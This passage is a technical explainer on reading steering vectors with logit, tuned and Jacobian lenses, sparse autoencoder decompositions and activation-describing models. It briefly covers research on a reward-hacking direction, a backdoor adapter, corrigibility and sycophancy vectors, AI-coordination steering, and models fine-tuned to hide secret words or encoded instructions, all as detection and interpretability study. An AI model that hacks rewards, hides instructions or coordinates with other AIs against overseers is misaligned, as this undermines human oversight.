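Searching a corpus, optimising a prompt and generating text are all ways to look for inputs that match a vector. A steering vector is a write direction, so we can also interpret it by looking at which tokens it makes the model more likely to produce. A lens estimates this by turning the vector into a ranked list of tokens. The simplest lens needs no corpus or training.

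### The logit lens

At the end of a transformer, a final normalisation rescales the residual stream. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, then gives every token a score called a logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies these last two steps to a vector from an earlier layer. For a steering vector $v$, the scores are

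$$\mathrm{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(v)$$

The highest-scoring tokens are those that adding $v$ should make more likely, and the lowest-scoring are those it should make less likely.

Suppose the residual stream has two entries, the vocabulary has three tokens, and $v = (1, 7)$. A common kind of normalisation divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, here $\sqrt{(1^2 + 7^2)/2} = 5$, which gives $(0.2, 1.4)$. It then multiplies each entry by a gain learned in training. With gains of 5 and 1, the result is $(1, 1.4)$.

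| Token | Row of $W_U$ | Score without gains | Score with gains | Cosine with gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | (1, 2) | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.99 |
| the | (4, 0) | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.58 |
| risky | (1, −2) | −2.6 | −1.8 | −0.47 |

Leaving out the gains would change which token ranks first. With them, "the" narrowly ranks first, but only because its row is so long. Some papers therefore rank tokens by cosine similarity, including *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025).

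The calculation takes very little compute. Qwen3.6-27B has 248,320 tokens in its vocabulary and 5,120 entries in its residual stream, so scoring every token takes about 2.5 billion operations, roughly a twentieth of what the model needs to process one token.

### What published token lists look like

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors with reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning, and published the top ten tokens for one vector in the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Half of them are forms of "to", such as "To" and "_to". The others include "So", "For" and some brackets. The list suggests that the vector affects how the model begins a sentence or a step in a solution, perhaps with phrases like "To find the area". It doesn't show why those openings would help the model get more answers right.

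A last-layer vector is also the easiest kind to read, because only the normalisation and the unembedding come after it. When the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B at different layers, most layers produced a similar average change in the final residual stream, but the last layer produced a different one. A token list for a last-layer vector may therefore be little help in interpreting vectors trained for the same purpose at other layers.

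Some vectors from earlier layers are readable too. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* applied the logit lens to a vector from layer 22 of a model fine-tuned to behave safely. Many of the top ten tokens were words for caution, in English and other languages. Vectors for the paper's other tasks did not appear interpretable. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that the tokens nearest to a steering vector often include words for the target behaviour, and gives examples from Llama 3 and GPT-2.

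High scores seem to be related to whether a vector can steer a model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used a logit lens measure to predict which concepts could be steered, and its predictions correlated with the results at 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. However, the measure depends on the score of a known target token, so researchers can't use it to identify which concept an unknown vector represents.

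### Why it fails in earlier layers

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain what the logit lens leaves out. Starting from the residual stream $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, the model's actual output is

$$\mathrm{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k(h_k)\Big)$$

where $F_k(h_k)$ is what layer $k$ adds to the stream. The logit lens sets the whole sum to zero. This matters for a steering vector because adding it also changes what later layers write. In the earlier example of a neuron that promotes French words, the steering vector switched the neuron on. The logit lens would miss the French words, since they come from the neuron's output and not from the vector itself.

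Belrose and colleagues found that the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token. The lens also consistently favours some tokens. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average probabilities it gave to tokens differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. The corresponding difference between the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B is 0.0068 bits.

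These problems make early-layer token lists hard to trust. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* found that a vector trained for mathematical reasoning matched programming terms at layer 2 and words about checking steps at layer 17. The paper suggests the model uses similarities between code and formal mathematics. But the programming terms could also be an artefact of the lens, which is least reliable in the earliest layers.

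*SV-Detect* (2026), which uses steering vectors to detect AI-written text, warns that the tokens from any single layer are noisy, so it relies on patterns that appear across several layers. This reduces random noise but doesn't remove a bias shared by those layers. The vectors come from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the model in which Belrose and colleagues measured a large bias. Random vectors are a useful control here too.

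### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' solution was to train a mapping for each layer that converts its activations into a form the unembedding can read:

$$\mathrm{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to bring the resulting predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones, while the subject model stays fixed. Each mapping took 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens, or 65 million tokens in total. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better.

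To read a steering vector $v$, one would compute $A_\ell v$ and leave out $b_\ell$, which is the same with or without the vector. But a lens that predicts the output well does not necessarily show what a vector does. Nanda points out in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) that the tuned lens learns from correlations. If an activation represents basketball, the model will often compute related ideas in later layers, and the lens learns to predict those too. It can therefore list concepts that are not yet in the activation, or that adding the vector would not produce.

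### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures effects instead of correlations. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it shows how quickly each entry of the final residual stream changes when someone slightly changes each entry at an earlier layer. As Barez and colleagues set out the definition, the J-lens averages this table over many prompts and pairs of positions:

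$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}^{t'}}{\partial h_\ell^{t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell v)$$

The change happens at position $t$, and $t'$ is $t$ or any later position. In the three-token example, suppose the later layers on average reverse the sign of the second entry. Then $J_\ell v = (1, -7)$, and "careful" and "risky" swap scores. Mazaheri (2026) notes in *Gathered, Not Admitted* that if the later layers had no effect on average, $J_\ell$ would leave the vector unchanged and the J-lens would be identical to the logit lens.

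Including later positions makes a large difference. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts about him, such as the sport he played, but "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. Nanda reports that versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens in Gurnee and colleagues' quantitative tests. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the resulting tokens as what an activation inclines the model to output across contexts, which can differ from what the model outputs in any one of them.

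Computing the lens takes little text but many backward passes. Each pass gives the derivatives for one entry of the final stream, so each prompt needs as many passes as the stream has entries. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts but found that ten worked almost as well. Nanda's team used 25 prompts of 128 tokens for Qwen3.6-27B. At 5,120 passes per prompt, this means processing about 16 million tokens, somewhat more than the 10-million-token dataset search without overlapping windows, but the lens can then read any number of new vectors with very little extra computation. Nanda's team also fitted a lens to the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, using four prompts and about an hour on eight H200s. Some lenses, including one for Qwen3.6-27B, are available on Neuronpedia.

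### Does it show what a vector makes the model say?

The most direct evidence comes from adding J-lens vectors to the residual stream. A token's J-lens vector is its row of $W_U J_\ell$, and the J-lens ranks tokens by how well their vectors match the direction. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested 300 words in each of 19 language models. In 18 of them, adding a word's vector about halfway through the network made that word the most likely of 1,500 candidates for 92 to 100 per cent of the words. In the other model, Qwen3-8B, the figure was 52 per cent there but 98.7 per cent at a later layer. The lens also predicted how the probabilities of other words would change, with an average rank correlation of 0.70.

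Those vectors are an easy test because they were built to promote a particular token. Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to change intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model can first work out that the country is France. Replacing France with another country along the J-lens directions changed the final answer, even though "France" appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

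Nanda, who reviewed the work at Anthropic's request, found this evidence convincing, but his team's replication on Qwen3.6-27B was mixed. Tests on other languages and misspelled words worked, but tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes or the model's weaker abilities. On questions like the champagne one, replacing the answer directly worked better than replacing the intermediate step, perhaps because the questions were too easy. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The J-lens may therefore be less useful for small, old models.

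A high rank also doesn't measure how much a concept matters. Mazaheri found three model components whose effects on a concept's J-lens ranking were within 12 per cent of one another, but whose effects on the model's answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

### Reading steering vectors with the J-lens

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reads directions in two ways. The first method ranks the whole vocabulary by the dot product between the direction and each token's J-lens vector, then lists both ends of the ranking. The second uses the gradient pursuit algorithm to approximate the direction as a sum of a few J-lens vectors with positive weights. The second method can be more informative when the top of the ranking is full of near-synonyms. Comparing the approximation with the original direction shows how much of the direction the chosen tokens leave unexplained.

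Vectors with an obvious everyday label can be easy to read. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) built a direction for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. At layer 35, the direction's top five J-lens tokens included "trick". The vectors the researchers made by optimisation were not very interpretable with the same lens. They suspect this is because concepts are sparse in a space with so many dimensions. Another possible reason is that training does little to favour vectors that match a token, since earlier experiments with different random seeds showed that very different vectors can have the same trained effect.

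In tests by De Schamphelaere and colleagues, J-lens tokens identified steering vectors more often than corpus passages did, but less often than texts from the MAEM.

The choice of layer also matters. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens was most informative between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the network. Its tokens were noisy before that range and mostly the model's immediate output after it. In *R-lens*, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) suspected that errors build up as the backward pass goes through many layers. Their R-lens changes the backward pass to reduce this, for example by treating the number each normalisation divides by as a constant. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't find it until layer 14.

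The R-lens tokens also seem to affect the models' answers. In nearly all the models, removing their directions reduced accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than removing the J-lens directions did. The R-lens had no advantage in the quantitative comparison for the smallest models. These tests used activations from prompts, so it's unclear how much the R-lens would help with steering vectors from early layers.

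### What a list of tokens can't show

Many concepts have no token of their own. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into pieces. If a lens shows only "photo", the concept could be photoperiodism or any other word that starts the same way. How serious this problem is depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean", which Nanda's team found among the J-lens results for ambiguous sentences, puns and crossword clues. The lens could not have shown this token if the vocabulary were English-only.

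Structural information is even harder to read from output tokens. A direction might mark a token as a copy of earlier text, or as the third item in a list. It could strongly affect what the model writes next, but the affected word would be different in every prompt. Averaging over prompts would spread the effect across the vocabulary, and the top tokens might be mostly noise.

Averaging can also cancel an effect completely. Suppose a steering vector makes a model agree with the user by raising the score of "yes" by 2 when the user hopes for a yes and lowering it by 2 when the user hopes for a no. If both situations are equally common in the prompts used to fit the lens, the average effect on "yes" is zero, even though the vector changes the score on every prompt.

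The J-lens also measures only the effect of very small changes, but steering often uses large ones. In the French example, the neuron's input was −1 before steering and 1 after. A tiny step along the vector would have left the input below zero and the neuron off, so the Jacobian for that text includes no effect on French words. French words could still appear in the average if the neuron is on in other prompts.

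Because of these limits, a meaningless token list is weak evidence that a vector has no meaning. A readable list is more useful, but it only suggests a hypothesis about what the vector does. For a read direction, such as the half of a backdoor adapter that detects Norway, the list would show the tokens that adding the direction promotes, and these may be unrelated to what it detects.

### Concepts with more than one token

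Two extensions of the J-lens from Gurnee and colleagues can name longer concepts, but both need a lot of preparation. Template Lens compares an activation with a list of concepts prepared in advance, and Oracle Lens trains additional models to generate phrases. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) proposes Concept Lens, a method that needs less preparation.

In their main example, Llama-3.1-8B has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", but the model should first identify the object as a black hole. At layer 24, the J-lens ranks the token "black" eighth, but that token could begin "black hole" or "black coffee". Adding the J-lens vectors for "black" and "hole" wouldn't solve this, because "hole black" would give the same sum.

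Concept Lens takes tokens from the J-lens ranking as possible first words, then gives the model the original prompt and asks it to complete each word into a candidate phrase. To make a vector for each phrase, it runs the model on an instruction to remember the phrase and an unrelated sentence, "The capital of France is Paris." The activations on that sentence carry some information about the phrase. Concept Lens subtracts the usual activations and averages over several positions to get the vector. It then passes the vector through the J-lens matrix and ranks the phrase alongside ordinary tokens by how well the result matches the original activation.

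To check that these vectors represent whole phrases, Gong and colleagues split single-token words into two pieces, such as "air" and "port". They made a vector from the pieces and compared it with the J-lens vectors of 500 words. The correct word was the closest match at least 98 per cent of the time in all five models.

The full method was less successful. On 2,400 prompts that each implied an unstated concept, it ranked the right concept in the top ten 36.6 per cent of the time with the J-lens and 54.5 per cent with the R-lens, compared with 21.7 per cent for Template Lens. A prompt counted as a success if the right concept reached the top ten at any one of many middle layers. Most failures happened because the right phrase was not among the candidates. When the researchers added it, Concept Lens ranked it in the top ten at least 80 per cent of the time.

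The vectors also affected the models' answers. When Gong and colleagues replaced one concept in an activation with another, the answer that fit the new concept entered the top ten in 28 to 61 per cent of trials, depending on the model and lens. Random directions of the same size did this in less than 5 per cent of trials.

Preparing Concept Lens for Qwen3.6-27B takes about six minutes on an A100 GPU if a J-lens already exists. But Concept Lens uses the original prompt to suggest candidate phrases, and a steering vector has no prompt. A researcher could instead write a list of possible phrases, such as "financial risk" and "medical risk", and use Concept Lens's scoring step to see which matches the vector best. Template Lens could also work without a prompt, although its list of 38,400 concepts contained only about a quarter of the concepts in this test. Gong and colleagues' benchmark contains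 only activations from prompts, so there is no evidence yet that either approach works for steering vectors.

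## Breaking a steering vector into sparse autoencoder latents

A lens describes a steering vector in output tokens, so it has trouble with concepts that have no token of their own. The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoid this problem because their labels are phrases, usually written from the text that activates them. If someone has already trained and labelled an SAE for the right layer, a researcher can try to write the steering vector $v$ as a weighted sum of a few latents' decoder directions $d_i$:

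$$v \approx \sum_i c_i\, d_i$$

The labels of the latents with the largest weights $c_i$ then describe the vector. Labeling the latents requires a corpus search only once, and the labels can be reused for every later vector at that layer. The decomposition could also separate concepts that are mixed in one vector. Ideally, the vector for formal language and legal topics described earlier would decompose into two latents with equal weights.

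Early attempts to break steering vectors into sparse autoencoder latents had mixed results. In 2024, Conmy and Nanda tried it on two vectors in GPT-2 XL. For the anger vector, they found a single latent that steered the model better than the original vector. For the wedding vector, they could interpret only part of it, and the version rebuilt from latents steered slightly worse than the original.

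### Why the encoder gives misleading answers

The easiest way to get the weights is to pass the vector through the SAE's encoder as if it were an activation. Mayne and colleagues tested this on a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They built the vector at layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B from 290 pairs of prompts, and encoded it with a public SAE that has 16,384 latents.

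For comparison, the researchers encoded a vector of zeros, which activates latents only through the encoder's bias, the constant it adds to each latent's input. The results were almost identical to those for the steering vector. The strongest latent, number 4888, reached 95.0 on the steering vector and 89.1 on the zeros, and four of the top five latents were the same. The researchers repeated the test with six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, and the same two latents ranked highest every time.

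One reason is that a steering vector has a much smaller norm than the activations used to train the SAE, so its dot products with the encoder directions are small and the bias dominates. Scaling the vector up doesn't solve the problem, because the vector also lacks the large component that ordinary activations share. On ordinary text, this component has a large negative dot product with the encoder direction of latent 4888, and a bias of about 86 offsets it, keeping the latent's input close to zero. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes the shared component, but the encoder still adds the bias, which now has nothing to offset.

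Negative weights cause a separate problem, even when the encoder has no bias. A steering vector may work partly by subtracting a latent's direction, but latent activations can't be negative. Suppose latents $a$ and $b$ have directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.05, and the steering vector is $v = 2a - 3b$. For simplicity, assume that each latent's encoder and decoder directions are the same. The dot product of $v$ with $a$ is $2 - 3 \times 0.05 = 1.85$, and its dot product with $b$ is $2 \times 0.05 - 3 = -2.9$, which ReLU turns into zero. The reconstruction is therefore $1.85a$, and the researcher doesn't see the label for $b$, the larger component of $v$.

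Now add a latent $c$ that plays no part in $v$ but points almost opposite to $b$, with a cosine of −0.8, and is at right angles to $a$. It fires more strongly than $a$:

| Latent | Weight in $v$ | Dot product with $v$ | Encoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| $b$ | −3 | −2.90 | 0 |
| $c$ | 0 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

Mayne and colleagues found a real case of this in a steering vector for corrigibility. Latent 14004 fired strongly on the prompts that showed the opposite of corrigibility, so the steering vector should reduce it, but the encoder gave it an activation of zero. Latent 3517, which has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with latent 14004, fired on the steering vector even though it rarely fired on either the corrigible or the non-corrigible prompts.

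Negative weights seem to be common. Of the latents that fired on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2 per cent fired more strongly on the negative prompts. For each of the seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the 100 latents whose activation differed most between positive and negative prompts were stronger on the negative prompts. These counts suggest that an encoder would miss about half of the important latents, although they don't give the true decomposition of each vector.

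### Encoding the texts separately

Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the activations before subtracting them. For $n$ pairs of prompts, with $f$ as the encoder, the weights are

$$c = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( f(h_i^{+}) - f(h_i^{-}) \right)$$

The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, whose shared component cancels the bias. The weights can also be negative. If the positive texts activate $a$ at 2 and the negative texts activate $b$ at 3, the result is the correct $2a - 3b$. However, the SAE reconstructs every activation imperfectly, so each pair now introduces two reconstruction errors.

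Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, used this approach on a refusal vector from Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, built from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. With an SAE trained on chat conversations, the three latents with the largest weights were easy to understand. Two with positive weights (1.55 and 0.92) fired at the end of harmful requests, and one with a negative weight (−0.79) fired at the end of harmless ones. Encoding the vector directly could not have given that last latent a negative weight.

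This method needs the texts that produced the vector, or similar ones. It doesn't apply directly to a vector trained for its effect on the model's output, such as a BiPO vector, or to one released without its data.

### Fitting the vector with gradient pursuit

Gradient pursuit uses only the vector and the decoder directions, not the encoder, so the bias has no effect. It looks for a small set of latents whose weighted sum best approximates $v$. It first adds the latent whose direction best matches the part of $v$ not yet explained, then adjusts the weights of all the latents chosen so far to reduce the squared error. It repeats both steps until it has the desired number of latents.

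The problem with negative weights remains if the algorithm allows only positive ones. In the example above, it would choose $c$ and then $a$, giving $2.4c + 1.85a$. This has a cosine of 0.86 with $v$, which looks like a good fit even though its largest component is wrong. If the algorithm allows negative weights, it chooses $b$ and then $a$, and recovers $2a - 3b$.

Allowing both positive and negative coefficients may still leave the decomposition ambiguous when two latents point in nearly opposite directions, because subtracting one is almost the same as adding the other. Mayne and colleagues suggest that each reading may be correct in different contexts. If latent 14004 is already active, adding the steering vector could reduce its activation. If it is inactive, adding the same vector could activate latent 3517 instead. They haven't tested this, but if it is right, some steering vectors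 have no single interpretation that holds for every prompt.

*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* applied gradient pursuit to several vectors. The clearest success was a refusal vector in Phi-3 Mini, which two latents reproduced well enough to replace it. Judging by their top-activating text, both latents appeared related to refusal, and one fired mostly on apologies. The same two latents had the largest weights when the researchers encoded harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracted the results, and another fitting algorithm, FISTA, also selected them. The choice of algorithm is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though all three methods used the same SAE. The quality of the reconstruction was less certain, since it got worse with either more or fewer latents and the researchers measured it on only 100 samples.

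Sycophancy was harder to break down. The three latents chosen for a sycophancy vector in Phi-3 Mini fired on answers that were sometimes wrong, on repeated phrases, and on multiple-choice questions after an answer had been given. None was clearly about agreeing with the user. The labels may have exposed an unintended difference in format in the multiple-choice questions used to build the vector, or the SAE may have had no suitable latent. The rebuilt vector also steered less well. When asked whether everyone should eat candy for every meal, the model began "Yes, I agree" but then often explained why it was a bad idea. In two Gemma models, no small set of latents reproduced the effect of sycophancy steering.

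The researchers also tried vectors trained without labels to cause large changes in later layers, and describe the results as weak. For one vector, a latent related to arithmetic turned the model's responses into arithmetic problems, but most of the other vectors had no accurate reconstruction.

Unmodified gradient pursuit also failed on the task vectors in *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*. A task vector makes a model perform a simple operation, such as giving the opposite of a word, without the usual examples in its prompt. The researchers instead used the encoder to get initial weights, then adjusted them by gradient descent so that the rebuilt vector performed the task with few latents. The result was easier to interpret and worked better as a task vector. The same approach could suit a steering vector if the researcher can score its effect, for example with the loss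 used to train it.

### Measuring which latents a vector changes

All these methods describe a steering vector by the latents it resembles. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measured which latents become more active in the text that the steered model writes. They generated text with and without the vector, ran both sets of text back through the model, and encoded the activations at the layer where they had added the vector. The effect on each latent is the difference in its average activation:

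$$y = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[f(x)]$$

Here $x$ is an activation from the generated text. The encoder never receives the steering vector itself, and an effect can be negative. The Gemma 2 2B experiments used 896 generated passages of 32 tokens for each vector, or about 29,000 tokens. Searching a 10-million-token dataset means processing about 350 times as many tokens, although generating a token takes longer than processing one from existing text.

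They used this to test whether latents' labels match their effects. One latent fires on the name of a month that follows a day, such as "January" in "1st of January". Adding its decoder direction made the model write digits, especially those found in years. This makes sense because a year often follows a date, but someone who found this latent in a steering vector's decomposition would probably expect it to produce months. Similarly, a latent for the word "say" increased the activation of a latent for "hello". For other latents, the label matched the effect better. The wedding latent, for example, mostly increased latents for wedding invitations and marriage.

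These measurements are also noisy. The month latent's largest effect, more than three times the size of any other, was on a latent that fires on 45 per cent of tokens and has no clear meaning. A few random vectors could serve as a control here too.

Chalnev and colleagues then measured the effects of 50,000 vectors and trained a linear function to predict the effects of new ones. For a new steering vector, this gives an estimated list of affected latents without generating any text. They tested the function by using it in reverse, to design vectors that would increase a chosen latent, a method they call SAE-Targeted Steering. GPT-4o mini rated the steered text for both topic and coherence, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings to get a score between 0 and 1:

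| Vector | Average over nine topics | London |
|---|---|---|
| SAE-Targeted Steering | 0.360 | 0.538 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.217 | 0.048 |
| Decoder direction of the matching latent | 0.129 | 0.006 |

In the London example, the SAE had a latent for the city, but adding its decoder direction didn't make the model mention London, even at high strengths. A decomposition could therefore correctly list a latent labeled "London" as a large component of a steering vector and still give readers the wrong idea of what the vector does.

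### Later studies

More recent work has found better ways to use SAEs on steering vectors, though the 2024 result that encoding the vector directly is misleading still holds. In 2025, *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits for Studying In-Context Learning* reported that a sparse sum of latents approximates task vectors well, and that some of those latents can, on their own, make a model perform the task.

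In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) encoded positive and negative texts separately and kept only the latents whose average activation differed most between them. They rebuilt each activation from these latents, added back the SAE's reconstruction error, and computed a steering vector from the results. On Llama-3.1-8B, keeping 1,000 latents improved vectors made by subtraction for five of six behaviours. The success rate for coordinating with other AIs, for example, rose from 38 to 46 per cent. With linear probes, the same filter lowered success for five of the six. Each test had only 50 prompts, so some differences amounted to a single response. The study also doesn't show that the vectors became easier to interpret, since a list of 1,000 latents is too long to serve as an explanation.

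In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) trained a new SAE for each steering vector, with only 16 latents and no decoder bias. They paired every activation from the positive texts with the most similar activation from the negative texts and trained the SAE on the difference between the two, so these differences are no longer unfamiliar inputs. The SAE's latents still can't be negative, but it can learn a direction that represents having less of something.

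To label each latent, the researchers added its direction to the model and had GPT-5.4 describe how the responses changed. They then kept only directions that were relevant to the positive texts, had the effect described, and didn't duplicate one another. For Qwen2.5-7B, a vector built by contrasting biomedical questions and answers with general instructions gave four components at layer 20: cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings, and diseases.

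The researchers tested whether the components had more specific effects than the original vectors by having another language model name the main concept that steering added to each of 128 responses. The names were more consistent for the components than for the original vectors in seven of the eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. In the exception, the original vector was built from unsafe text and was already narrowly about cyberattacks. The researchers also applied the same filter to randomly chosen differences and found that some of the components' advantage came from the filtering. The vectors for unsafe text also contained components that made the model decline requests, and removing these changed its behaviour at the earlier of the two layers tested.

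This approach loses the main attraction of SAEs, because every new vector needs its own SAE and labels. It also needs thousands of example texts, and no human raters checked the labels. The decomposition isn't unique either. When Hiramatsu and colleagues replaced the SAE with singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in a dataset, the components were about as consistent as the SAE's but often had different meanings. For one vector built from unsafe text, the SAE gave disruption, grooming, hacking and explosives, while singular value decomposition gave only the word "online".

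### What the dictionary has to contain

A decomposition can use only the latents in the SAE, so it depends on the SAE's training data. Kissane and colleagues trained a second SAE on the same layer of the same chat model, with the same settings but using text from the Pile instead of conversations. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to approximate the refusal vector better than a single latent from the chat SAE did. The two Pile SAE latents with the largest positive weights fired at the end of the assistant's responses and on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Someone with only this SAE could have concluded that the refusal vector was uninterpretable.

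Kissane and colleagues think this happened because harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, so using one of the SAE's roughly 33,000 latents for them would do little to lower its training loss. The training text mattered more than whether the activations came from the base or chat model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the refusal vector better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. The study trained only one SAE of each kind, on one small model.

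A steering vector might have one component in a small SAE and several in a large one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that some latents in a larger SAE were missing from smaller ones, while others resembled latents in the smaller SAEs. It also found that latents' decoder directions could be broken down into more basic parts, and it recommends trying SAEs of several sizes. Larger SAEs contain more concepts but can still lack a particular one. When Chalnev and colleagues moved to the larger Gemma 2 9B, they found no latent specific to London in the SAE they used, so they combined latents for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom.

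One way to detect a missing concept is to count the latents needed to approximate the steering vector well. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, uses this count to measure whether an SAE contains a given vector. If a steering vector needs as many latents as a random direction, the labels are probably of little use for interpreting it. A close fit with a few latents is a better sign, but it can still include a wrong latent, as in the example with latent $c$.

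The labels can also be wrong. One of the latents chosen for the sycophancy vector seemed to respond to repeated phrases, judging by the text that activated it most. But when the researchers gave Phi-3 Mini exam questions with each possible answer in turn, the latent fired most on the correct answer 56.1 per cent of the time. It did much worse on another set of questions, so "correct answers" isn't a reliable label either.

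## Language models that describe activations in words

A verbaliser is a language model that takes a vector as input and describes it. It can in principle name anything that can be put into words, while SAE labels can only name concepts in the SAE's dictionary. It also states a meaning directly, whereas the MAEM writes example texts and the reader has to work out what they have in common. But a description such as "this vector represents financial risk" is harder to check than an example text, which can be run through the subject model to see how well it matches the vector.

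### Inserting a vector into a prompt

Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, need no training. The researcher writes a prompt with a placeholder, for instance a request to explain the meaning of "?". They then replace the placeholder's embedding, or its activation at a later layer, with the vector and let the model continue the text.

A vector from a middle layer is unlike anything the early layers normally process. This was also a problem for the MAEM before training.

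The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) applies Patchscopes to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. It also adds the difference to the model as a steering vector and examines the output. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) point out in *Activation Oracles* that this requires tuning for each task. ADL's designers used about 100 runs to choose the steering strength, because the results were best when the model was close to incoherence.

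### Training on questions and answers

LatentQA, also from 2024, trains a copy of the subject model to answer questions about that model's activations. The activations come from running the subject model on conversations in which a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's first message) gives the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The researchers know the correct answer to a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" because they know the system prompt.

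Karvonen and colleagues trained similar models on more varied data and called them activation oracles. An oracle's prompt gives the layer number, then one placeholder for each vector, then a question. After the second layer, the program scales each vector to the length of the residual stream vector at its placeholder, as in the MAEM, and adds it there. LatentQA instead replaces the stream with the vector. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacing the stream after the second layer, the activations at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

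The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

| Training task | Examples | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the text just before or after the activations | 600,000 | The text itself |
| Answer yes-or-no questions, for example about sentiment or tense | 336,000 | Seven labelled datasets |
| Answer questions about system prompts | 64,000 | The LatentQA data |

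Training took 10 hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B and 90 GPU-hours on H200s for Llama-3.3-70B. Each oracle can read activations from layers about a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through its subject model. It also did well on yes-or-no questions about activations from layers in between, but much worse on those from the earliest layers.

In the main tests, the oracles had to report information that the input text did not contain. One test used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The researchers saved each model's activations as it processed a demand for the word, then asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B had learned to follow encoded instructions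 without revealing them, and the oracle was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. The oracles had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model.

These scores are slightly favourable to the oracles, because the researchers wrote two questions for each task and used the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. Even with this advantage, a single answer from an oracle is often wrong. The oracles were not trained to express doubt, so their wrong answers look the same as their right ones.

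### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers, and nobody knows everything an activation encodes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers by training two models together. The verbaliser describes an activation in English. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must have contained most of the activation's information.

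They measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE). With $h$ as the activation, $\hat{h}$ as the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ as the average activation, this is

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

The FVE is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. If the reconstruction also has length 1, its squared distance from the activation is $2(1 - \cos(h, \hat{h}))$, so a cosine of 0.9 gives a squared distance of 0.2. If the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 0.5, the FVE is $1 - 0.2/0.5 = 0.6$.

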